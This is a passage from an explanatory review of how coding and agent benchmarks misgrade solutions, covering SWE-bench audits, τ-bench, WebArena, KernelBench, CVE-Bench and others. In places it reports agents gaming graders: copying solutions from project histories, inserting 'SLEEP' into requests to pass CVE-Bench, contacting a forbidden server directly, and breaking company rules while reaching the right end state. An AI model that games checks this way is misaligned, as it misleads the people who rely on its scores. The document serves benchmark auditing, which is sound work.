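| | Aggarwal and Hu | test rejects some reasonable fix | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, agents and a researcher | broken task, including low-coverage tests | 27% |
| | OpenAI, engineers | broken task, including low-coverage tests | 34% |
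| | Aggarwal and Hu | test rejects some reasonable fix | 35% |
| | Dan and colleagues | unstated requirement or contradiction | 21% |

Aggarwal and Hu's rate for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain than their rate for SWE-bench Verified. They had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks they could safely assume were sound, so they couldn't measure how often their judges wrongly flagged a sound task.

OpenAI has an interest in the outcome of its audits because it develops some of the models that these benchmarks score, and it benefits if a task its models fail turns out to be broken. The timing of the second audit could also raise suspicion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. In June, the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark because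 some models had copied solutions from project histories, and Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation the following month.

Self-interest is unlikely to explain most of OpenAI's findings, though. Scale AI had a strong incentive to defend its own benchmark, yet when it revised the benchmark it found a similar share of tasks with missing or contradictory instructions. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University found an even higher share of overly strict tests. Their study isn't fully independent of OpenAI, since it uses OpenAI's earlier annotations and one of its models as a judge alongside Claude. But Claude alone did as well as the two judges together on the labelled tasks.

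Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro, but it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and so had a commercial reason to find fault. According to VentureBeat, it found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. This figure combines false passes with false fails and counts attempts instead of tasks, so it doesn't belong in the same table as the other figures.

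### What a solver can reasonably infer

The estimates differ partly because auditors disagree about how much a task has to state. Brand and Denain say their estimated error rate would have been closer to 5% if they had relied more on knowledge of each project's conventions. Professional programmers often receive vague requests and work out the missing details from the surrounding code. On this view, a model that ignores a project's conventions has made a mistake, and a benchmark that spells out every detail no longer tests this important skill. Brand and Denain also note that selecting clearly written issues already makes SWE-bench Verified less like ordinary engineering work.

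Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task text and tests. They were told to accept details that follow from an existing convention, but without the code they often couldn't check whether one existed, so some of their flags may be wrong. In other cases, the code could have revealed a strict requirement that they overlooked. Both problems are good reasons to give auditors access to the code, as OpenAI did in its second audit.

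The argument works only if a programmer can infer the required detail from the code. A programmer might guess from a project's style that a helper function should be called `get_annotation`, but not that the solution needs such a helper. They also can't tell from the report of a missing zero that the same pull request will fix two other issues.

A correct solution can fail because it follows a convention. In django-16667, a date field crashes when someone submits an extremely large number for the year, month or day. Returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". In django-11790, a login form should again tell the browser the maximum length of a username. One patch stored the limit as the text "255", as Django's own text field does, and produced the same web page as the reference solution,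 but it failed because the test required the number 255. When Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the page, 22 of the 23 failed patches they regraded passed.

Recent scores complicate OpenAI's claim that the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified are extremely difficult or impossible. Based on the results Vals AI lists, Claude Opus 5 fails only about 20 of the 500 tasks, so it probably passes at least 60 of the 82. It may have inferred the missing details from the code, guessed them, or remembered them from training, as OpenAI suspects GPT-5.2 did on some tasks. A high pass rate therefore doesn't prove that a careful programmer could have worked out what the tests required.

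Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Researchers would ask models to supply the unstated details, first from the issue text alone and then with access to the code. If access to the code helps a lot, the details can probably be inferred from it. If newer models can supply them from the issue text alone but older ones can't, memory is a more likely explanation.

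Test writers can also avoid the dispute by not testing ambiguous cases. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE had at least one requirement that the prompt didn't state and that most models with successful attempts had skipped. In one of them, the prompt allowed two interpretations of a setting that makes a text window follow new output. The official tests checked the setting's initial state only with automatic scrolling turned on, where both interpretations give the same result, so a model could pass with either one.

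## Tests that accept incorrect solutions

A test that skips an unclear case can't reject a correct solution over that case, but it can't catch a mistake there either. Researchers call a patch that passes a benchmark's tests "plausible" because the tests may have missed a mistake. Since 2025, they have checked plausible patches that coding agents submitted for SWE-bench Verified, mostly using new tests written by language models. Their results suggest that at least one in ten of these patches was wrong, and possibly one in five.

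### Two ways for a fault to go unnoticed

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the weaknesses of test suites into two kinds. The first is a coverage gap, where the tests never run some of the code that matters. For example, if a `median` function handles lists of odd and even length separately and the tests contain only odd-length lists, the function can pass whatever it does with even-length ones. One agent's patch for the task sympy-20801 refers to an error type, `SympifyError`, that it never defined. Python reports an undefined name only when it runs the code that uses it, and the benchmark's tests never ran that code.

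The second kind is a semantic blind spot, where the tests run the faulty line but check nothing that would reveal the fault. For example, the `median` function passed without sorting because its only test used a list that was already in order.

The original test for the task django-10973 accepts some incorrect solutions. The issue asks that Django, a web framework, pass the password through an environment variable when it starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. Python accepts only text as the value of such a variable, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The test doesn't check for this conversion because its password, "secret", is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and passed. These patches fail when the password is a number.

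The tests for sympy-22714 accept a patch that skips a faulty check instead of fixing it. A user created the point (1, 2) with SymPy's automatic evaluation switched off, and the program stopped with an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although both coordinates were real. With evaluation off, SymPy's function for the imaginary part returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The reference solution checks whether the imaginary part is known to differ from zero. The patch from the agent CodeStory skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This lets the user create the point, but it also allows points with imaginary coordinates, and the benchmark's tests don't include any such point.

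### PatchDiff

This example comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which examined 877 plausible patches by three agents. The agents had scored 62.2%, 60.2% and 53.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so even its pass-to-pass tests leave out the project's other test files. Wang and colleagues first ran all the existing test files, ignoring tests of coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line, and tests that gave inconsistent results. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed, which lowers the three scores by 4.5 points on average. One of these patches, for django-13279, encoded session data in a form that Django's existing decoder couldn't read. The decoder's test was in a file that the benchmark doesn't run.

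To find further mistakes, they built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that can tell a patch from the reference solution:

1. **Skip identical patches.** PatchDiff compares the two code changes without their comments and drops the patch if they match.
2. **Choose functions to test.** It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. It then selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, preferring those with the shortest path.
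3. **Write tests.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches and the surrounding code. It has to work out how the patches differ and write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It gets ten tries per function and can repair tests that fail with both.
4. **Discard unreliable tests.** PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

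PatchDiff found a test that exposed a difference in behavior for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of them. The true number of patches that behave differently is probably higher, since a small model may miss some differences.

### From different to wrong

A different patch can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand, using the issue text, the code and the results of both sets of tests.

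| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something that had worked, as in sympy-22714. Six fixed only part of the issue, three made an unrelated harmful change, and two contained plain programming errors. Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference solution only because the test used meaningless input, and the other two because the reference solution contained changes the issue didn't need.

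The large undecided group shows how often an issue doesn't specify the right behaviour. In matplotlib-25311, a plotting library crashed when a user tried to save a figure, because the part of the figure that draws it on the screen couldn't be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves that part out of the saved figure, and it is still empty after the user reloads the figure. The reference solution makes it available after loading. The issue only asks for saving to work, so both may be acceptable.

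The paper gives two figures for the effect on scores, 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the main text. Only the second follows from the data, and the paper contains no calculation that leads to 6.2. If 28.6% of all 260 suspicious patches are wrong, there are 74 wrong patches. Another 23 failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff detected no difference, which brings the total to 97 of 877, or about 11%. The three agents' average score was 58.5%, and 11.0% of that is 6.4 points.

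The estimate is higher after correcting for an imbalance in the sample, which happened to include too few patches that had already failed the developers' tests (11 of 77, compared with 45 of 260 overall). Of the other 66 sampled patches, 11 were wrong. Applying that rate to the 215 suspicious patches that the developers' tests had not caught, then adding the 68 known failures, gives about 104 wrong patches, or 12% of the passes and 6.9 points.

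The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, 31% of the passing patches would be wrong and the scores would fall by 18 points. There is no evidence that the true figure is close to 31%, but the review can't rule it out. Because the sample was only 77, the share of certainly wrong patches among the suspicious ones could also plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 38%, which would put the total share of passing patches that are wrong between 8% and 14%.

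### UTBoost and the program that reads the log

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to add tests that did not target any particular patch. It gave the model the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model chose the files where new tests belonged, then the functions, then the lines, and then wrote the tests. UTBoost ran them on the reference solution and on patches from 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard. When a patch's results differed from the reference solution's, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

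They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 (16%) were wrong. One example, seaborn-3010, concerns a function that fits a curve to data points and should handle missing values. The original test removes both the x and the y value of a point. An IBM agent's patch passed this test, but it raises an error if only the x value is missing.

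The study also examined the grader's parser, which reads the log of a test run and extracts each test's name and result. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description with the result on the next. For one of them, the parser had recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a better parser, which changed the lists of required tests in 271 of the 500 tasks. Most of the parser's errors didn't affect the grades, but 79 patches had passed only because of these errors.

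Together, the new tests and the new parser exposed 169 wrong patches, two fewer than the sum of 92 and 79. Presumably, both caught the same two patches.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 tasks, but the later SWE-ABS paper, which has the same first author, credits it with strengthening only 10. The counts differ because the two papers use different patches. SWE-ABS counts a task as strengthened only if the new tests reject at least one passing patch by one of the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. A year after UTBoost, these stronger agents apparently no longer made the mistakes that its tests catch on the other 16 tasks. The claim that SWE-ABS strengthens 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost is based on the count of 10.

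### SWE-ABS

Yu, Cao and colleagues try to close both kinds of gap. They used GPT-5 for the steps that need a language model.

1. **Write more tests.** The model reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes tests for further cases.
2. **Loosen them.** It then looks for tests that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general.
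3. **Find the relevant code.** A technique called program slicing selects the lines that supply values to the changed lines or use values from them. If a patch changes how `median` picks the middle element, the slice includes the line that sorts the list and the line that returns the result. To keep the analysis manageable, it stays within the same function or class.
4. **Cover that code.** The system records which of the selected lines the tests run, and the model writes tests for the rest.
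5. **Create wrong patches.** The model writes up to two mutants per task. A mutant is a version of the solution with a subtle mistake that the original tests miss.
6. **Sort the mutants.** Three language-model judgments decide by majority whether a mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference solution.
7. **Adjust the tests.** If a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test that catches it. If a mutant turns out to be equivalent to the reference solution but fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

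A mutant for astropy-14365 shows what the later steps can find. Astropy, a library for astronomers, reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value, and it should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No". The original tests contain only the first two spellings, so the mutant passes.

Closing coverage gaps had little effect. The tests from the early steps already rejected passing patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251. Blind spots seem to be the bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified, or at least the one a strong language model is less likely to fix by simply writing more tests.

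In total, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. On a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the average loss was 16.46 points, so a benchmark can be difficult for models and still have weak tests. (OpenAI's reviewers had also found low-coverage tests there.)

### Changes on the leaderboards

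All 30 agents changed rank under the SWE-ABS tests. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% (first row of the table).

| Agent | Original score | New score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |
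| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |

The original scores of the 30 agents were all within 8.4 points of one another, and several were tied, so small changes were enough to reorder them. In a separate comparison, Yu, Cao and colleagues retested 29 models that worked with only a command line and had original scores ranging from 8% to 74.4%. Between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches failed the new tests, but no model moved by more than three places, and the top model stayed first. A ranking can therefore put leading agents in the wrong order and still correctly show which models are much weaker.

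The UTBoost corrections changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard rankings. Amazon's Q Developer agent had been first with 55.0% and the agent devlo second with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's passing patches and three of devlo's turned out to be wrong, so the two agents tied at 53.6%.

PatchDiff's results also differ by agent. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on the original tests, but its lead would be 2.2 points without the suspicious patches. Most of those patches are in the undecided group, so this doesn't establish that the two agents were almost equally good.

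### Are the new tests too strict?

A language model that writes tests from the reference solution can make the same mistake as developers who write tests for their own fix. SWE-ABS instructs the model to write general tests, but also to adjust the inputs or expected outputs until the reference solution passes. The resulting tests can therefore require other solutions to reproduce arbitrary choices or errors in the reference solution.

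Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found overly strict ones in 53. In pytest-7205, a testing tool crashed when displaying certain data. The reference solution displays the data safely and happens to shorten it to 42 characters. One of the new tests failed any patch with longer output, although the issue has no length requirement. The researchers corrected or removed such requirements before calculating the main results.

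The paper describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks. The paper doesn't measure what share of correct patches the tests reject. It shows that when the 53 tasks aren't counted, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average loss falls from 14.56 to 11.22 points.

The 53 tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but still account for 23% of the rejections after the correction. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or the correction may have missed some of the strict requirements.

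The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Most of the rest involved the wrong type of data or mishandled limits. But none of the named categories is for correct patches that the tests rejected by mistake, so the exercise does little to check whether the rejections were right.

Some of the published examples of tests accepting incorrect patches are convincing. In django-16527, the "Save as new" button should appear to anyone with permission to add an item, but one patch shows it only to people who may both add and change items. In sphinx-8265, a patch turns the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid.

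The paper's leading example is weaker. A database password is normally text, and the paper's summary of the issue in django-10973 doesn't mention non-text passwords. Converting the password to text is sensible, but a reviewer could reasonably accept a patch that doesn't. The 25 patches might therefore belong in PatchDiff's undecided group.

To use invented numbers, suppose 120 of 1,000 passing patches are wrong, and new tests reject 90% of the wrong patches (108) and 10% of the 880 correct ones (88). The tests would reject 196 patches, almost exactly the share that SWE-ABS rejected, but 45% of those 196 would be correct. Nobody has measured the real rates. Engineers could estimate them by reviewing a random sample of rejected patches, mixed with accepted ones, without knowing the tests' verdicts or seeing the reference solutions.

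Until someone does this, the fall from 78.8% to 62.2% is best read as an estimate that may be several points too large. The fall is probably not mostly an artefact, though, because the developers' tests alone rejected 7.8% of the patches in the earlier study.

### Why the estimates differ

| Check | Passing patches | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 8% |
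| PatchDiff and manual review (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 11%, or up to 31% with undecided patches |
| UTBoost's added tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | 1% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 11,041 | 15% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 20% |

The methods differ in how thoroughly they search for wrong patches, and a weak search can produce a low figure even when many patches are wrong. UTBoost's model didn't see the patches it was supposed to expose. PatchDiff used a small model but showed it the patches, so it could target a particular difference. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and tried its tests on deliberately wrong solutions before applying them to real ones.

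The two studies also use different standards of proof. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it failed a developers' test or the reviewers were certain it was wrong. SWE-ABS requires only that the patch fail a new test. Many patches that Wang and colleagues would have left undecided may therefore count as wrong in SWE-ABS.

Finally, the patches came from different agents. The agents in the PatchDiff study solved 53–62% of the tasks, and the top 30 in SWE-ABS solved 70–79%, so the second group's patches include solutions to harder tasks, where there may be more ways to get something subtly wrong. Results for a newer model don't suggest that the problem has gone away. The SWE-Proof audit found that 29% of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches violated a formal specification, although this standard differs from those used in the other studies.

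The SWE-ABS results can be used to roughly estimate the false-pass rate, which none of these percentages measures. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If these failures and the 2,184 patches rejected by the new tests were all wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%. The true rate would be higher if the original tests rejected some correct patches, and lower if the new tests did.

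### What maintainers thought of passing patches

A project's maintainers can also judge patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether to accept each one as they would in their normal work, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

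The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions, all of which their projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The models' average score from the maintainers was 24.2 points lower than their average score from the tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it.

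METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing patches being unacceptable. The two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches, which is 58% of the rate at which they accepted human patches, so 42% would be a closer figure. This estimate is uncertain because the human rate comes from only 47 patches. If the true human rate were 55% or 81%, both of which are plausible, the estimate would be about 28% or 51% respectively.

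The 42% may include patches that work correctly. The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the first two mean that the tests wrongly passed the patch. A patch rejected for long-winded code or the wrong style may still do everything the issue asks. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall percentage for faulty behaviour, so its gap of 24.2 points doesn't measure the same thing as PatchDiff's 6.4 points.

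The mix of problems that maintainers found in passing patches also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

The maintainers may have missed some functional faults. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them less suspicious. But their objections went beyond minor finishing touches. Even when METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored about half as high as they had on the tests. About 85% of the human patches met a similar standard.

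The maintainers in the study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, so they are weak evidence against the much higher shares of overly strict tests that other audits found.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an earlier and smaller study that used larger tasks. The human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in the other study. One model attempted 18 of the tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed some of its patches and found none that a project could accept without changes. They counted a patch as incomplete if it behaved incorrectly or lacked necessary tests or documentation. Some of the code did work, so the tests were right to pass it if they were only meant to check that. The models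 in both studies also had only one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat its results as a limit on what the models can do.

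## Faulty checks of an agent's final answer or final state

When agents book flights, search websites or operate computers, the grader inspects the final reply or the state the agent left behind, such as a changed database. These checks are often simpler than a test suite, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues, who defined task validity and outcome validity, also measured how much such faults change scores on several widely used benchmarks.

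### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these two conditions into questions for developers. Ten cover the task and its environment, such as whether the agent can reach the stored answers. The questions about outcomes depend on how the grader works. If a language model judges the reply, have the developers tested its accuracy? If the grader compares end states, does the stored state allow for every acceptable result? The remaining questions cover reporting, including whether the developers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

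Seven of the ten benchmarks violated each condition, but missing one question was enough to count as a violation. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its prompt doesn't specify which versions of Python and other tools the agent has. τ-bench got full marks for task validity in the detailed assessment, although the paper's introduction uses it as an example of a benchmark without task validity. Only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, missed no questions for either condition. The experiments on individual benchmarks better show how far off the scores are.

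### Passing by doing nothing

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the company doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it.

Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail set. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. Because it does the same thing each time, it also scores 38% on τ-bench's stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all of several attempts. A few other tasks only require the agent's messages to contain a short text such as "4". An agent that sends the customer the entire database also passes those, scoring 40% on the airline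 tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

The paper describes these numbers as overestimates of performance, which is true for the two trivial agents because they deserve a score of zero. A real agent's score isn't necessarily 38 points too high, because the agent may have looked up the ticket, read the rules and refused. The flaw is that the grader can't distinguish such an agent from one that crashed.

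One response to faulty checks is to drop tasks. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, calls τ-bench's annotations noisy and uses only 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. It excludes tasks that don't change the database or that require a transfer to a human. This suited the study, which needed errors to have a visible effect, but a benchmark without impossible tasks no longer tests whether an agent can refuse a request.

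In March 2026, Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which includes fixes that users had proposed for the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The benchmark's software page lists more than 75 of these fixes, and Sierra now marks the original version by Yao and colleagues as outdated. Anyone comparing two τ-bench scores has to check which version produced each.

### WebArena's text matching and model judge

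*WebArena* (2023) contains 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. When a task asks for information, the grader checks whether the reply matches the reference answer exactly, checks whether the reply contains it, or has a language model judge whether the two mean the same thing. When a task changes a website, a program inspects the database or the resulting page.

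Zhu and colleagues found that the text search ignores everything in a reply except the text it looks for, so an agent can pass by including a lot of irrelevant information. The model judge is also too lenient. It accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A", which helps an agent that does nothing to pass 4.4% of the tasks. In another task, the user asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Together, these faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

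WebArena's graders also reject correct work. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent, describes tasks that ask for a "draft" of an email to a shop owner through the contact form. The grader checks the form for the text, so an agent that submits the email leaves the form empty and fails. Some reference answers contain typos, and an agent that spells the words correctly fails the exact match. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on another agent, corrects wrong labels in 71 WebArena tasks, or 9% of the benchmark. In one, the reference answer was 24 orders, but the correct answer was 21.

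Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, estimated how much these false fails matter. They ran GPT 5.5 on a subset of 165 tasks, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the websites. Reviewers then checked every failed run against the website's state, the screenshots and the agent's reply. They overturned a fail only if the agent had demonstrably met the task's requirements.

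| Setup | Passed by the grader | Successful after review | Successes the grader missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 16% |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 | 20% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 25% |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 | 19% |

The review raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. It also removed most of a puzzling drop in successes when the agent without a guide was given ten extra steps. The drop was from 49 to 43 according to the grader, and from 58 to 57 after the review.

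The reviewers didn't check the runs that had passed, so the audit could only raise scores. If some of those passes were false, the corrected scores are too high, but the share of genuine successes that the grader missed is larger than the table shows. Gan and colleagues also cite *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that rule-based graders can miss successful runs. Their result isn't directly comparable to the 1.4 to 5.2 points of overestimation, because the agents and tasks were different.

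### Two ways to repair WebArena

*Surfer 2* replaces text matching with a majority vote among five separate runs of GPT-4.1 on each answer. This should catch occasional slips, but all five runs are likely to share the model's systematic mistakes.

*WebArena Verified*, a revision by the software company ServiceNow, followed an audit of all 812 tasks. It grades a structured form that the agent fills in, instead of using a model judge or searching for text within a reply. The form states whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page, and includes a status and any data the agent found. The grader converts dates, prices and other common types of data to a standard format before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". For an impossible task, the agent has to report a specific status, such as "not found", so an empty reply no longer passes.

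WebArena-Verified's grader checks what the agent did by reading a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. It doesn't depend on page layout, and researchers can use it to regrade old runs without restarting the websites. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that should retrieve some data but only opens the right page. The new grader fails this agent, which the original grader passed.

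For one baseline agent, the revision reduced false fails by about 11%. The paper's abstract doesn't say whether this means 11% of the false fails or 11 percentage points, so the figure is hard to compare with the audit of GPT 5.5. Scores on the harder subset, WebArena Verified Hard, also need care because the abstract lists 137 tasks while ServiceNow's documentation lists 258.

The new check can miss correct results. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that can call a website's programming interface directly, without clicking through the pages. Such an agent can reach the right result without producing the browser traffic that the grader expects. The paper therefore combines the corrected tasks with WebArena's older checks of replies and website states. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download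 the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require.

Text matching can also work reasonably well if developers write the rules carefully. In *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, the grader matches whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100", and it treats "thirteen" and "13th" as the same number. It agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs compared. The two could still share some mistakes, but they disagree so rarely that there is little reason to pay for a model judge.

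### Checks that miss the effect

In KernelBench, models write faster versions of kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The grader gives a new kernel and a trusted implementation the same random numbers and compares their outputs. It varies the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the array that holds them. Zhu and colleagues show a kernel that passed although it reads uninitialised memory when the array is too short for the number of parallel threads.

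Random numbers are also useless for testing some functions. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the mean of its output is always 1 divided by the length of the list. If the task is to compute that mean, a kernel that ignores its input and returns this constant will pass every time.

To estimate the effect, they asked the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests that exposed them. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on a published collection of AI-written kernels. The share that counted as correct fell by 31 percentage points. Some of the rejected kernels may still have met the task's requirements. Programmers often tune a kernel for one array size, and a failure at another size is a mistake only if the task requires the kernel to handle that size.

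CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker works out data that the database never displays by sending requests that make it pause if a guess about the data is right, and timing the response. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log. But the log contains the text of each request, so the command can appear there even if the database never executed it. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a request, which raised measured performance by 32.5 points.

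Another attack makes the application contact a forbidden server. CVE-Bench's grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and the agents could contact it directly because they were on the same internal network. Blocking direct contact cut the agents' success rates by 10%. Some of the researchers behind the checklist had built CVE-Bench, and they fixed both faults. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the revision had reduced the overestimate.

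### Websites that change

A correct check can also become wrong within a year of a benchmark's release. OSWorld tests agents on tasks in ordinary computer software. Many graders in its Chrome browser section use the names of page elements to find information on live websites. When the websites changed their design, addresses or functions, 13 of the section's 46 tasks broke. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on the section by 28 points.

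The agent could probably have lost at most 28 percentage points, because 13 of the 46 tasks were broken and it would have had to complete all 13 correctly to lose that much. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so those 13 account for only 3.5 points of the overall score. Its developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in 2025.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't isolate its test files from the agent, so a perfect score didn't prove that the agent had done any of the work.

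### Cheap checks before release

Developers could have found most of these faults without a large audit. The table pairs each fault with a check that should expose it.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| τ-bench and WebArena pass an empty reply on impossible tasks | Run an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench passes a reply that contains the whole database | Run an agent that returns everything it can find |
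| Changed websites break OSWorld's graders | Rerun a known correct solution regularly |
| WebArena fails an agent that sends the email | Run a correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the grader |
| CVE-Bench's forbidden server is open to agents | Inspect hard tasks that agents always pass |
| KernelBench and CVE-Bench miss the effect of the code or command | Run solutions that are wrong on purpose |

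An agent that does nothing is a trivial baseline that costs almost nothing to run, but Zhu and colleagues credited only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, with reporting any trivial baseline. GAIA used a search engine. Six of the ten had a known correct solution that developers could run automatically. The exceptions were WebArena, OSWorld, GAIA and the database benchmark BIRD.

Comparing all agents' results on each task can also help find errors. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if every agent passes a hard one, there may be a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, agents kept passing in trial runs, which revealed the open server. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard makes such patterns easy to see because it shows how often each agent solved each task. Neither pattern proves that a grader is wrong, since agents may share a real weakness or a task may be easier than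 its developers thought.

A good result on one of these checks rules out only one kind of fault. On BIRD, an agent that does nothing scores 0%, which Zhu and colleagues take as confirmation that the grading is rigorous. But they also report that almost 12% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. Running a correct solution through the grader can also miss faults. One BIRD question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The grader passes the query that matches the reference answer and fails the other, so testing only the matching query would not reveal the problem.

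### The right end state by the wrong means

None of these checks addresses a limit that τ-bench's creators had acknowledged, namely that an agent can break the company's rules and still leave the database in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task and had GPT-5 review the transcripts. A success counted as clean only if the agent had:

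- followed the company's rules,
- described those rules correctly,
- reported prices, times and other data accurately,
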